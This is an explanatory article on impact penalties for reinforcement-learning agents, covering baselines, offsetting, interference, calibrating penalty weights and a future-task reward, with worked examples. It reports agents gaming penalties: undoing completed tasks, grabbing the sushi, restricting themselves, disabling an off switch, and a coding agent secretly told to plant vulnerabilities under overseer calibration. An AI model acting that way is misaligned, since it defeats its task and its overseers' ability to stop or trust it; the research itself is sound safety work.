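# Impact measures that penalize effects the intended task requires

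## How an impact penalty comes to charge for the task itself

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The idea comes mostly from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. People who write such rewards tend to describe the task well and forget the rest of the world. For example, a reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't account for vases broken on the way. A general penalty for change would protect the vases without anyone having to list them. The AXRP podcast's notes to its interview with the researcher Victoria Krakovna (2021) describe the goal as minimizing large effects that are "not absolutely necessary" for the objective. But the usual penalties compare the world with a reference state and penalize any difference, whether or not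 the task requires it.

Suppose someone asks an agent to cure cancer and penalizes it for changing the world. If the cure works, fewer people die each year than would have died without it. The agent is penalized for this departure from the reference state, and it could reduce the penalty by killing enough other people to hold the death rate constant. The example assumes a crude measure that tracks the death rate and little else. A finer measure would penalize the killings too, but it would still penalize the cure, because the survival of patients is a change on any measure that counts people.

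### The formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline, or reference state, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number, and the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that number counts against the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had already proposed the same structure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on.

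The task enters this formula only through R_spec. The deviation measure takes two states as input and no description of the task. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer can add reward for every good consequence only when the task is simple, so most good consequences add no reward and are still penalized. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge performance. The baseline therefore need not be a good outcome, and the penalty can pull the agent towards a world without a cancer cure even though that world is worse.

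Raw physical change is a poor measure of deviation. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument about an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. By this measure, killing every human would be a tiny change compared with displacing that much mass. Two better-known measures are based on the agent's options instead.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compares how easily the agent can get to each possible state from the actual state and from the baseline. It averages the losses over all states:

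d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, while moving the vase to a shelf costs little or nothing.

Attainable utility, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of states. It averages how much the agent's best achievable score on each function has changed. It usually counts increases as well as decreases, so it also penalizes the agent for gaining abilities. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains as well as losses can obstruct desirable change more than penalizing losses alone.

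### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the episode (a single run of the task) began. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action, so this baseline includes the effects of its earlier actions.

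With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. Under relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state. This is called interference, where the agent prevents changes it did not cause in order to reduce its impact penalty. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the human also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

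The initial inaction baseline creates its own bad incentive, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes effects of its earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline. The killings in the cancer example are a form of offsetting. A milder case is an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because undoing an earlier action no longer brings the world closer to the reference state.

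A baseline that replaces only the agent's last action with inaction also misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high building. One step later the vase is falling but intact. By the time it hits the ground, nothing the agent did last could have saved it, so it breaks in the baseline too and the comparison shows no difference. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

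Rollouts capture wanted delayed effects as readily as unwanted ones. When the agent releases its cancer cure, the simulation includes the patients who will survive because of it, so the penalty counts their survival before it happens.

### Required effects and intended effects

The penalty should not necessarily exempt every effect the task requires, because an effect the agent could not avoid may still be unwanted.

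A required effect is a change produced by every available way of completing the task. The other terms describe an effect's relation to the objective. A task effect is part of the objective or a wanted consequence of achieving it, such as the patients' survival. An instrumental effect is a change outside the objective that the agent makes on the way to achieving it. An incidental effect, or side effect, is a change that the objective neither includes nor needs.

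Suppose an agent has to go to the shop from a house with one door. Opening the door is a required effect and an instrumental one. Leaving it open is incidental, because the agent could have closed it and nobody wanted strangers or the wind to come in. An exemption for "the door is open", granted because nobody can leave without opening it, would also cover letting in strangers and wind. A required effect can also be one that nobody asked for. For example, any cure for cancer reduces what hospitals earn from treating it. Whether an effect is required also depends on what the agent can do. If the house had a back door, opening the front one would no longer be required.

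Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks. An agent walking from A to B can avoid breaking a vase in its path by taking a slightly longer route. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large the reward for it. With a penalty, they argue, the designer can set the weight λ high enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but low enough not to outweigh the large reward for the omelette. The designer must then rely on λ to distinguish the two cases.

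### When the charge does harm

Adjusting the penalty weight λ sometimes solves this problem. If every plan that completes the task incurs the same penalty for required effects, that penalty doesn't affect how the agent ranks those plans, and only avoidable impact distinguishes them. For this to work, completing the task must still score higher than doing nothing, and the agent must have no way to remove the penalty after collecting its reward.

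Another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds is close to this harmless case. A box blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to push it. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. With all three baselines, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the longer route. A simpler measure, which gives the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, failed with all three. Any push was irreversible, so the required push already incurred the maximum penalty, and pushing the box into the corner added nothing to it.

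The successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the experimenters tried eight penalty weights for each set-up and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what they really wanted. A designer has no such score outside a test environment.

The penalty for effects the task requires does harm when it exceeds the task's reward, because the agent then does nothing. It also does harm when the agent receives the reward once but the penalty at every step, because the agent can then gain by undoing its work after receiving the reward. A less obvious harm comes from the choice of λ.

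In an example with invented numbers, completing a task carefully earns a reward of 1 and has an impact of 4. Completing it carelessly earns 1.2 and has an impact of 5, and doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. The careful plan beats the careless one only if λ is above 0.20, and it beats inaction only if λ is below 0.25. The example then adds 2 units of required impact to both completing plans. The table gives each plan's reward minus its penalty.

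| Plan | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.22 | λ = 0.17 | λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, impact 4 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Careless, impact 5 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Careful, impact 6 | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Careless, impact 7 | −0.90 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the added impact, no λ selects the careful plan. The careful plan still beats the careless one only when λ is above 0.20, because the two plans differ by as much as before, but it now beats inaction only when λ is below about 0.167. As λ falls, the agent does nothing until λ reaches about 0.171, then switches directly to the careless plan. A single added unit of impact would have been enough to eliminate the range of λ that selects the careful plan.

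A designer can restore a range of λ in which the careful plan scores highest by increasing the reward for completion. Adding 1 to both plans' rewards makes that range 0.20 to 0.33. Doubling both rewards does not help, because it also doubles the bonus for carelessness. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward at a level the AI can come close to without much difficulty. In this example, a cap of 1 removes the bonus for carelessness. For either remedy, the designer has to know roughly how much impact the task requires, or what a careful plan can achieve.

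Without that knowledge, the obvious procedure is to start with a very large λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe. The designer might lower λ a million times while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Even in the easier version of the illustration, going from 0.30 to 0.15 skips the safe range. Their deeper worry was that a safe range may not exist. If people report and discuss the fact that the AI did something, and this affects economic policy or the future of AI, then every useful action has a large impact. In the terms used here, the required effect is then big enough to close the gap.

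Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning about step size and add a case in which finer steps would not help. An AI runs a chemical plant, and the penalty measures the mass of waste released compared with an idle plant, whether the waste is harmless or toxic. If λ is high, the AI shuts the plant down. If λ is low enough for the plant to run, the AI favors whichever reaction makes the least waste by mass, which may be the toxic one. They find a similar problem in chaotic environments, where any movement eventually changes the weather. Every plan except inaction then incurs a large penalty before the agent has done anything that matters.

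### Calibrating λ as the agent acts

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ as the agent acts instead of looking for a single right value. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action open to the agent, and the penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action is from its score for a designated baseline action. After every action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, then raises λ if the loss was above a target rate and lowers it otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below the target, even if an adversary picks the situations.

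Calibration helps when the right λ changes over time. In a grid world where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter, the calibrated agent harmed an animal on almost the same share of steps as an agent using attainable utility with a fixed λ (22.9% against 22.5%), and it earned a higher total reward (70 against 62).

The penalty does not exempt effects that the task requires. It counts every deviation from the baseline action, and because it uses absolute differences, an action that the overseers rate as better than the baseline is penalized as much as one they rate as equally far below it. The proof relies on a value of λ above which the agent always takes the baseline action, which the authors assume is harmless. If that action is to do nothing, the agent meets the guarantee by not doing its task.

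When this procedure is applied to the harder version of the illustration, with a loss of 1 for carelessness, a loss of 0 for anything else and a target of 5%, λ ends up oscillating around 0.171. The agent does nothing about 95% of the time and acts carelessly the rest of the time. The loss rate is on target, but the agent never chooses the careful plan. Overman and Bayati themselves caution that a method for controlling long-run rates is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

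In their main experiment, any reduction in the penalty for doing the task came from the choice of baseline, not from calibration. A coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The baseline action was to submit the least thorough patch, which is already an attempt at the task, so the agent was not penalized merely for submitting a fix. With a target of 5%, the system deployed a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. Always submitting the baseline patch solved 12.0%, while an unconstrained agent solved 29.0% and deployed vulnerable patches in 55.0% of cases.

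## Undoing the task and cleaning up after it: the choice of baseline

Early work on impact measures treated offsetting as simply bad. Alexander Turner wanted impact measures to give agents no reason to offset. According to Lindner and colleagues, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to mitigate offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline in their relative reachability paper, partly because of an experiment with a vase on a conveyor belt.

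### The vase on the belt

The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off, and moving does not reduce that reward. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode.

Every deviation measure led to that behaviour with both the starting-state baseline and the stepwise baseline. With the initial inaction baseline, the reference world soon contains a broken vase, and many agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. The table gives the results for that baseline. Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Discounted versions depend on how many steps away a state is, while undiscounted versions depend only on whether the agent can reach it.

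| Measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Does the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Yes |

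Krakovna explained in her interview with AXRP why a measure of lost options penalizes saving a vase. In the baseline, the vase is already broken. An agent with an intact vase needs a few steps to break it, so the broken-vase states are slightly further away. An undiscounted measure ignores those steps, so if it counts only losses, the agent receives no penalty for the rescue and has none to offset.

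These results are again for the best of the eight penalty weights, so a "yes" means that none of them prevented offsetting. This is expected, because once the agent has its reward and moving doesn't reduce it, the agent gains by removing even a tiny penalty on the safe vase. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in the same world, so the failure came from the penalty.

### The open door and the red light

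Krakovna later decided that some offsetting is good. She argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, written as Vika (2020), that the stepwise baseline removes both good and bad offsetting.

Her first example is an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a wind that will knock over a vase in the house if the door stays open. The agent should close the door behind it, which undoes its own earlier action.

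The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, even with inaction rollouts. When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the actual state ends with a broken vase. In the rollout from the baseline state, where the agent stayed inside, the door is shut and the vase is intact. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase immediately, before the wind breaks it.

One step later the agent is outside, and the baseline becomes the world in which it does nothing from there. In that world the door stays open and the vase breaks. If the agent walks on to the store, the vase breaks in both rollouts and it receives no further penalty. If it closes the door, the vase survives only in the actual rollout. A measure that counts only losses then adds no penalty, while one that also counts gains adds a second penalty for the surviving vase. Neither measure cancels the first penalty,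 so if closing the door takes any time, the agent does better by leaving it open.

The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the door of the house stayed closed. If the vase broke, the agent would be penalized for the rest of the episode, and it can avoid this by closing the door.

In the red-light example, which has higher stakes, an agent drives along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward at B. After it accelerates, the car keeps rolling at constant speed unless the agent acts. The light ahead is red, and a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout predicts the collision at the moment of acceleration, so the agent is penalized for it then, whether or not it later hits anyone. The collision is then the default, so running the light adds no penalty, and Krakovna thinks that stopping probably would. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with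 one in which the car never left A, so it gives the agent a reason to brake.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested instead that the example called for a measure that incorporates knowledge of what the objects are, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon startled off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should penalize the pedestrian's death more, since it removes more options than startling a pigeon. When another commenter pressed her, she agreed that impact measures probably need some such knowledge. This dispute is about how large the penalty for an effect should be, but the red light problem comes from when the agent is penalized, so a more accurate penalty for the pedestrian's death would not fix it.

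A designer could also keep the stepwise baseline but change what counts as doing nothing. The relative reachability paper had already described a problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash at any moment, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that even the initial inaction baseline is unsafe if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the default. A default driver that stops at red lights would deal with the second example. It would not deal with the door unless the default also closes doors, so the designer would have to build much of the missing knowledge into the default.

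### What the two cases require

In both the belt and the door examples, the agent changes what would otherwise have happened, and a later action can reverse the change. A penalty that compares states cannot distinguish between the two cases.

The two cases call for opposite behaviour, however. The agent must be able to lower its penalty by offsetting delayed effects it has set in motion, but not by reversing the effects its task was meant to achieve. The difference is whether the effect belongs to the task. The rescued vase does, because the task is to keep the vase from breaking. The open door is an instrumental effect, and the wind in the house is no part of going to the store.

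In both cases, the stepwise baseline forbids offsetting and the initial inaction baseline allows it. Krakovna notes that the starting-state baseline avoids the tradeoff, but it gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the human in the earlier example.

### Rewarding the finished task

Krakovna prefers to use the initial inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect task effects. She thinks it unreasonable to expect a reward function to list everything the agent should not do, but designers already have to specify what the agent should do, and that includes which effects belong to the task. The reward should therefore be state-based, so that the agent receives it in every state where the task is complete.

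In an example with invented numbers, the belt episode lasts ten steps and the agent can take the vase off the belt at the first step. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent 0.2 for every step on which the vase is safe. The table shows total reward minus total penalty.

| What the agent does | Single reward of 1 | State-based reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the vase safe | −1 | 8 |
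| Puts it back after one step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Never touches it | 0 | 0 |

With the single reward, keeping the vase safe is the worst of the three options. A larger single reward would not help, because putting the vase back would still score 1.8 more than keeping it safe. With a reward of 5, for example, the scores would be 4.8 and 3. The state-based reward removes this advantage because the agent loses 1 and saves only 0.2 for every step on which the vase is not safe. Any reward above 0.2 per step would be enough. The agent still has reason to close the door, because the reward does not depend on it.

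The belt world had shown signs of a badly designed reward from the start. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version, the agent learned to take the vase off the belt and put it back repeatedly, collecting the reward each time. She fixed this by making the returned vase move ahead of the agent, out of reach, and later grew less keen on the test. State-based rewards need care too. In her post, she suggests rewarding the agent either for an intact vase or for a vase off the belt. Unless the designer rules it out, the second would also reward the agent for a vase that has fallen off the end and smashed.

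### Restarting the baseline

For designers who cannot write a state-based reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives task reward. After the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward, the baseline becomes the world that would follow if it did nothing from then on. The vase is safe in that world, so putting it back on the belt would increase the penalty. Until the agent receives its reward, the original baseline still applies. The front door is closed in that baseline, so an agent on its way to the store has a reason to close it.

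Restarting the baseline when the agent receives task reward only works if rewards are sparse and the designer has added no small bonuses for progress. A bonus for getting out of the house would restart the baseline with the door open. If the agent received task reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step, which would make it the stepwise baseline. For the same reason, restarts are not useful with a state-based reward.

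The wind may also arrive after the agent has reached the store and collected its reward. Krakovna therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, so that the measure still penalizes the agent for a vase that is about to fall. But the original problem returns when the agent can clean up a mess only after its reward arrives, because the measure penalizes the agent for the mess once, at the restart, and the agent gains nothing by cleaning it up.

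There is a technical cost to giving up the stepwise baseline. An agent can compute it from the previous state alone, as standard reinforcement learning methods prefer. The initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the episode began. Krakovna offers two versions without that dependence:

- The designer draws one state at random from the inaction rollout and uses it as the baseline throughout. A state drawn early, with the sushi still on its belt, would presumably bring back some of the interference that the inaction baseline was meant to prevent.
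- The agent pays a single penalty at the start, based on a comparison between a rollout of its own policy and a rollout of inaction. When a commenter objected that such a penalty depends on the whole policy, Krakovna suggested choosing a random number of steps, running both policies for that long and comparing where they end up. This needs a complete model of the environment, while inaction rollouts need only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

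### Objections

Lindner and colleagues accept the distinction between good and bad offsetting, but they raise three objections to solving the problem through the reward.

The first is that completed states can contain harm. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be high enough to make it pursue those states despite their side effects. In the illustration, the agent receives a net 0.8 on every step with the vase safe. If saving the vase required further damage, the agent would accept any damage with a penalty below 0.8 per step. A designer could lower the reward to just above 0.2, but would need to know in advance how large a penalty the task itself incurs. The penalty weight λ was hard to set for the same reason.

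Their second objection is that many tasks have no completed state, and the agent instead collects reward at various points as it works. Restarting the baseline doesn't help much here either, because frequent rewards make it more like the stepwise version.

The third objection is that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In the illustration, the agent would lose 7.2 if it were shut down after the first step. With the single reward, it would lose nothing and would avoid the remaining penalties.

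An experiment in the relative reachability paper makes this objection more serious. There the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to disable the switch when they counted only losses, and to leave it alone when they counted gains as well. On the belt, it was counting gains that produced offsetting in undiscounted relative reachability. The only measure that passed both tests with this baseline was undiscounted unreachability, which failed in the earlier example with the box. A state-based reward would fix the belt result, but it would also give the agent another reason to disable the switch. (The off-switch result did not hold in a second test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.)

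Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and that the field needs a new baseline. They also object to inaction rollouts, because an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing under them, and propose simulating the agent's own policy instead. In the door example, their proposal would penalize the agent only if it was not going to close the door, much like Krakovna's single penalty at the start.

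Armstrong objects that impact penalties can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In his example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no use for. The direct route to the blue button incurs a penalty because it passes near the red one. If the robot first blocks its own ability to move south for a number of turns, the red button stays effectively far away, and the robot can take the direct route with little penalty.

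Armstrong first raised this objection against the stepwise baseline, but it applies equally to the initial inaction and starting-state baselines. His follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to penalties defined by the best the agent could do, as in attainable utility, rather than to the stepwise baseline's resetting every turn. The agent can change that quantity by restricting itself. A penalty that depends only on the actual and baseline states, whatever actions are open to the agent, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no such reason to restrict itself. This solves the problem only partly, because an agent that cannot delete an action from its repertoire may be able to put itself in a state where the action no longer works, which has much the same effect. The objection is therefore a problem for measures based on the agent's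 options, and it doesn't help a designer choose between baselines.

### An open question

By her 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna no longer considered the stepwise baseline the best option, but she had no satisfactory replacement. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether a reward function could cover the good consequences of something like a cancer cure or the internet, where most of the benefit comes from what people do afterwards. Krakovna was not sure. She mentioned restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but called the idea "a bit hacky". She also had doubts about the initial inaction baseline. The longer an agent works continuously, the more the world in which it never acted differs from the real one, and the less relevant the comparison seems. She thought there might be a better baseline that nobody had found, or there might be no good answer.

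Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it for grid worlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. They rejected the starting-state baseline because it penalizes changes the agent did not cause, and the initial inaction baseline because it can keep penalizing the agent for a single action, as it does with the safe vase on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for each effect and does not penalize inaction.

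Those reasons are sound for their grid worlds. A vat breaks in the same step the agent smashes it, and the trapped person does not move, so there are no delayed effects like the wind through the door. But the baseline did not solve the problem of required effects. Rescuing anyone required breaking a vat, and with only the task reward and the impact penalty, the agent rescued the trapped person in fewer than 1% of episodes. Tong and colleagues raised that to more than 99% by adding a separate reward for improving the other person's situation.

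## Keeping future tasks possible: the method of Krakovna and colleagues

An agent receives a reversibility reward for still being able to return to its starting state. If the task needs even one irreversible act, the agent loses the whole reward, so the reward no longer discourages further damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent making an omelette. Once it has broken an egg, it can't return to the starting state, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

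Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people will want other things done later in the same environment. Breaking a vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it, and it wouldn't matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again. The method therefore rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks, so the agent loses more reward the more of these tasks it rules out.

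Suppose there are ten equally likely future tasks. Making the omelette rules out one of them, and the fire rules out nine.

| Outcome | Future tasks left | Reversibility reward kept | Future-task reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Omelette | 9 | 0% | 90% |
| Kitchen fire | 1 | 0% | 10% |

### The future-task reward

At every step, the agent receives its ordinary task reward plus an auxiliary reward:

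r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s), summed over all future tasks i

Each future task consists of reaching one goal state, and F(i) is the probability of task i. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal, so F(i) is 1 divided by the number of states. They expect these simple goals to cover more complex ones. For example, an agent that keeps each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both vases.

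V_i(s) is the value of task i from state s. If the agent needs N steps to reach the goal, the value is γ^N, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.90 and one 500 steps away is worth 0.007. A goal the agent can no longer reach is worth 0.

D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every step before that. It represents the probability that the current task stops at that step and the future one begins. After discounting, these weights add up to 1, so a longer task does not get more total weight.

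The reversibility reward is the special case in which the only future task is returning to the starting state. The general method includes this task among its equally likely goals, so the agent still loses some reward for every act that the reversibility reward would penalize.

The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. This improves on the earlier relative reachability experiments, which chose the weight using a hidden score, because a designer can see whether the agent completes the task. But finding that value still requires trying different weights, and Krakovna and colleagues tried only eight, each about three times the last. Steps that large could skip a narrow range of safe weights. Krakovna told AXRP that a range of weights had worked in the box world,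 but she did not know whether this would hold in more complex environments.

### Interference and the reference agent

On its own, this reward again gives the agent an incentive to interfere. In the sushi example, future tasks involving the dish become impossible once the human eats it, so the agent gains by taking the dish away.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and an imaginary reference agent that follows it from the start of the episode. At each step of the current task, the algorithm works as follows:

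1. It moves the reference agent one step along the baseline policy.
2. It draws a future task at random and simulates both agents heading for the goal by the best route, each from its own current state.
3. If one agent arrives first, it waits for the other. If both arrive, the task is worth γ^n, where n is the number of steps the slower one took. If either never arrives, the task is worth 0.
4. It averages over several draws, multiplies by β and D, and adds the result to the task reward.

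The basic algorithm is the same without the reference agent. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, the rule that both must arrive reduces to a simple formula:

V_i(s, s′) = min(V_i(s), V_i(s′))

Here s is the agent's state and s′ is the reference agent's. The agent gets no credit for keeping a future task possible if that task would have become impossible anyway.

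The paper includes a two-state example that shows the effect. In a version with invented numbers, a dish is either uneaten or eaten, and each state is the goal of one equally likely future task. If the agent does nothing, the human eats the dish at the first step. If the agent keeps the dish, it can still have it eaten one step later. With γ = 0.9, the future tasks have these values after the first step:

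| What the agent does | Goal: uneaten | Goal: eaten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the dish, no reference agent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Leaves it, no reference agent | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Keeps the dish, with reference agent | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Leaves it, with reference agent | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Without the reference agent, keeping the dish earns almost twice as much reward as leaving it, but adding the reference agent makes leaving it slightly more rewarding. Changing the probabilities of the future tasks would be a poor substitute, because in this example the "eaten" goal would have to be at least ten times as likely as the other before the agent left the dish alone.

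In deterministic environments, the reward with a reference agent creates the same incentives as relative reachability measured against the initial inaction baseline. For each goal, relative reachability penalizes the agent by V_i(s′) − min(V_i(s), V_i(s′)). The agent can't affect the first term, so reducing the penalty is the same as increasing the future-task reward. Krakovna told AXRP that the paper was meant more to put existing ideas on a firmer footing than to introduce a new method, and that she found it reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure from a different starting point.

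### What the theorem guarantees

The paper also gives the first formal definition of interference in this line of work. Let W(π) be the expected total discounted reward from following policy π from the starting state when the agent receives only the auxiliary reward and no task reward. An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. The aim is for an agent with no task to have nothing to gain by departing from the baseline.

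Krakovna and colleagues prove that their reward with a reference agent meets this condition in every deterministic environment. The proof rests on the waiting rule. If the reference agent needs n′ steps to reach a goal, the agent can never earn more than γ^n′ for it, however quickly it could get there itself. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ^n′ for every goal. No other policy can do better on any goal at any step, so none can do better in total. (The proof gives every step the weight 1 − γ, so it applies to tasks without an end point.)

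The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this guarantee is narrow because the definition specifies only which policy should be best when there is no task. It does not specify how the reward should rank the other policies, and an agent with a task has to choose among those. For example, an agent crossing the sushi restaurant departs from the baseline whether or not it grabs the dish on the way. Krakovna agreed that this matters and called the definition the best precise one she had found, but not the final answer.

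The theorem also does not cover random environments. In the paper's example, a visitor walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the visitor in those cases, and in the other 90% it should not break the vase.

The algorithm simulates the agent's world and the reference agent's world separately, so the visitor may break the vase in one but not the other. The agent therefore gains by interfering when a future task needs the vase. If we ignore distances, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the agent does nothing. If it blocks the visitor, its own vase is safe and the probability rises to 0.9.

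Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both worlds the same random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events. The visitor then does the same thing in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing by blocking. But the real world has no seed to set, and they do not know how to apply the idea outside simulations.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches. Sushi is the restaurant described earlier, Vase has a vase on the shortest path, and Box has the box the agent has to push aside. The two Soko-coin worlds are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, with two or three coins to collect and the same number of boxes in the way. On the quickest routes, the agent pushes boxes into positions from which it can't recover them.

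The Soko-coin worlds are the clearest test of required effects because a coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task itself is irreversible whatever the agent does with the boxes.

The table shows interference per episode in Sushi and side effects per episode in the other worlds. The figures are averages over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

| World | No added reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact, no baseline | Future tasks, exact, with baseline | Future tasks, learned, no baseline | Future tasks, learned, with baseline |
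|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only in Vase, where the agent could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. In Box and both Soko-coin worlds, it did no better than no auxiliary reward. Its clean result in Sushi is accidental, because the agent can't return to the starting state there whatever it does and so has no reversibility reward to protect.

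The exact method avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in Soko-coin-3. The learned version uses a neural network to estimate the value of a goal from a given state, so the agent does not need to store a value for every state-goal pair. It was markedly less reliable, even in these tiny worlds, removing about three quarters of the side effects in Box and Soko-coin-2 and about two thirds in Soko-coin-3.

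### What the agent still pays for required effects

The future-task reward does not exempt effects that the task requires. Each coin the agent collects rules out every future task that needs that coin in place. It improves on the reversibility reward because, after collecting a coin, the agent can still lose reward by ruling out other future tasks.

The more future tasks a job has to rule out, the less the penalty can protect the rest if the agent is still to do the job. In the kitchen illustration, suppose the omelette earns a reward of 1. The penalty for making it is a tenth of β, so the agent cooks only if β is below 10. With β just under 10, the penalty for each further task ruled out is almost 1, and the penalty for the fire is almost 8 more than for the omelette alone. If the job had to rule out five of the ten tasks, the agent would do it only if β were below 2, and the penalty for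 each further loss would then be less than 0.2.

The method also can't distinguish the effects a task requires from side effects. The minimum in the formula caps the agent's auxiliary reward for a future task at what the reference agent would get. A cancer cure that made thousands of new things possible would earn no auxiliary reward for them, while anything it made harder would reduce that reward.

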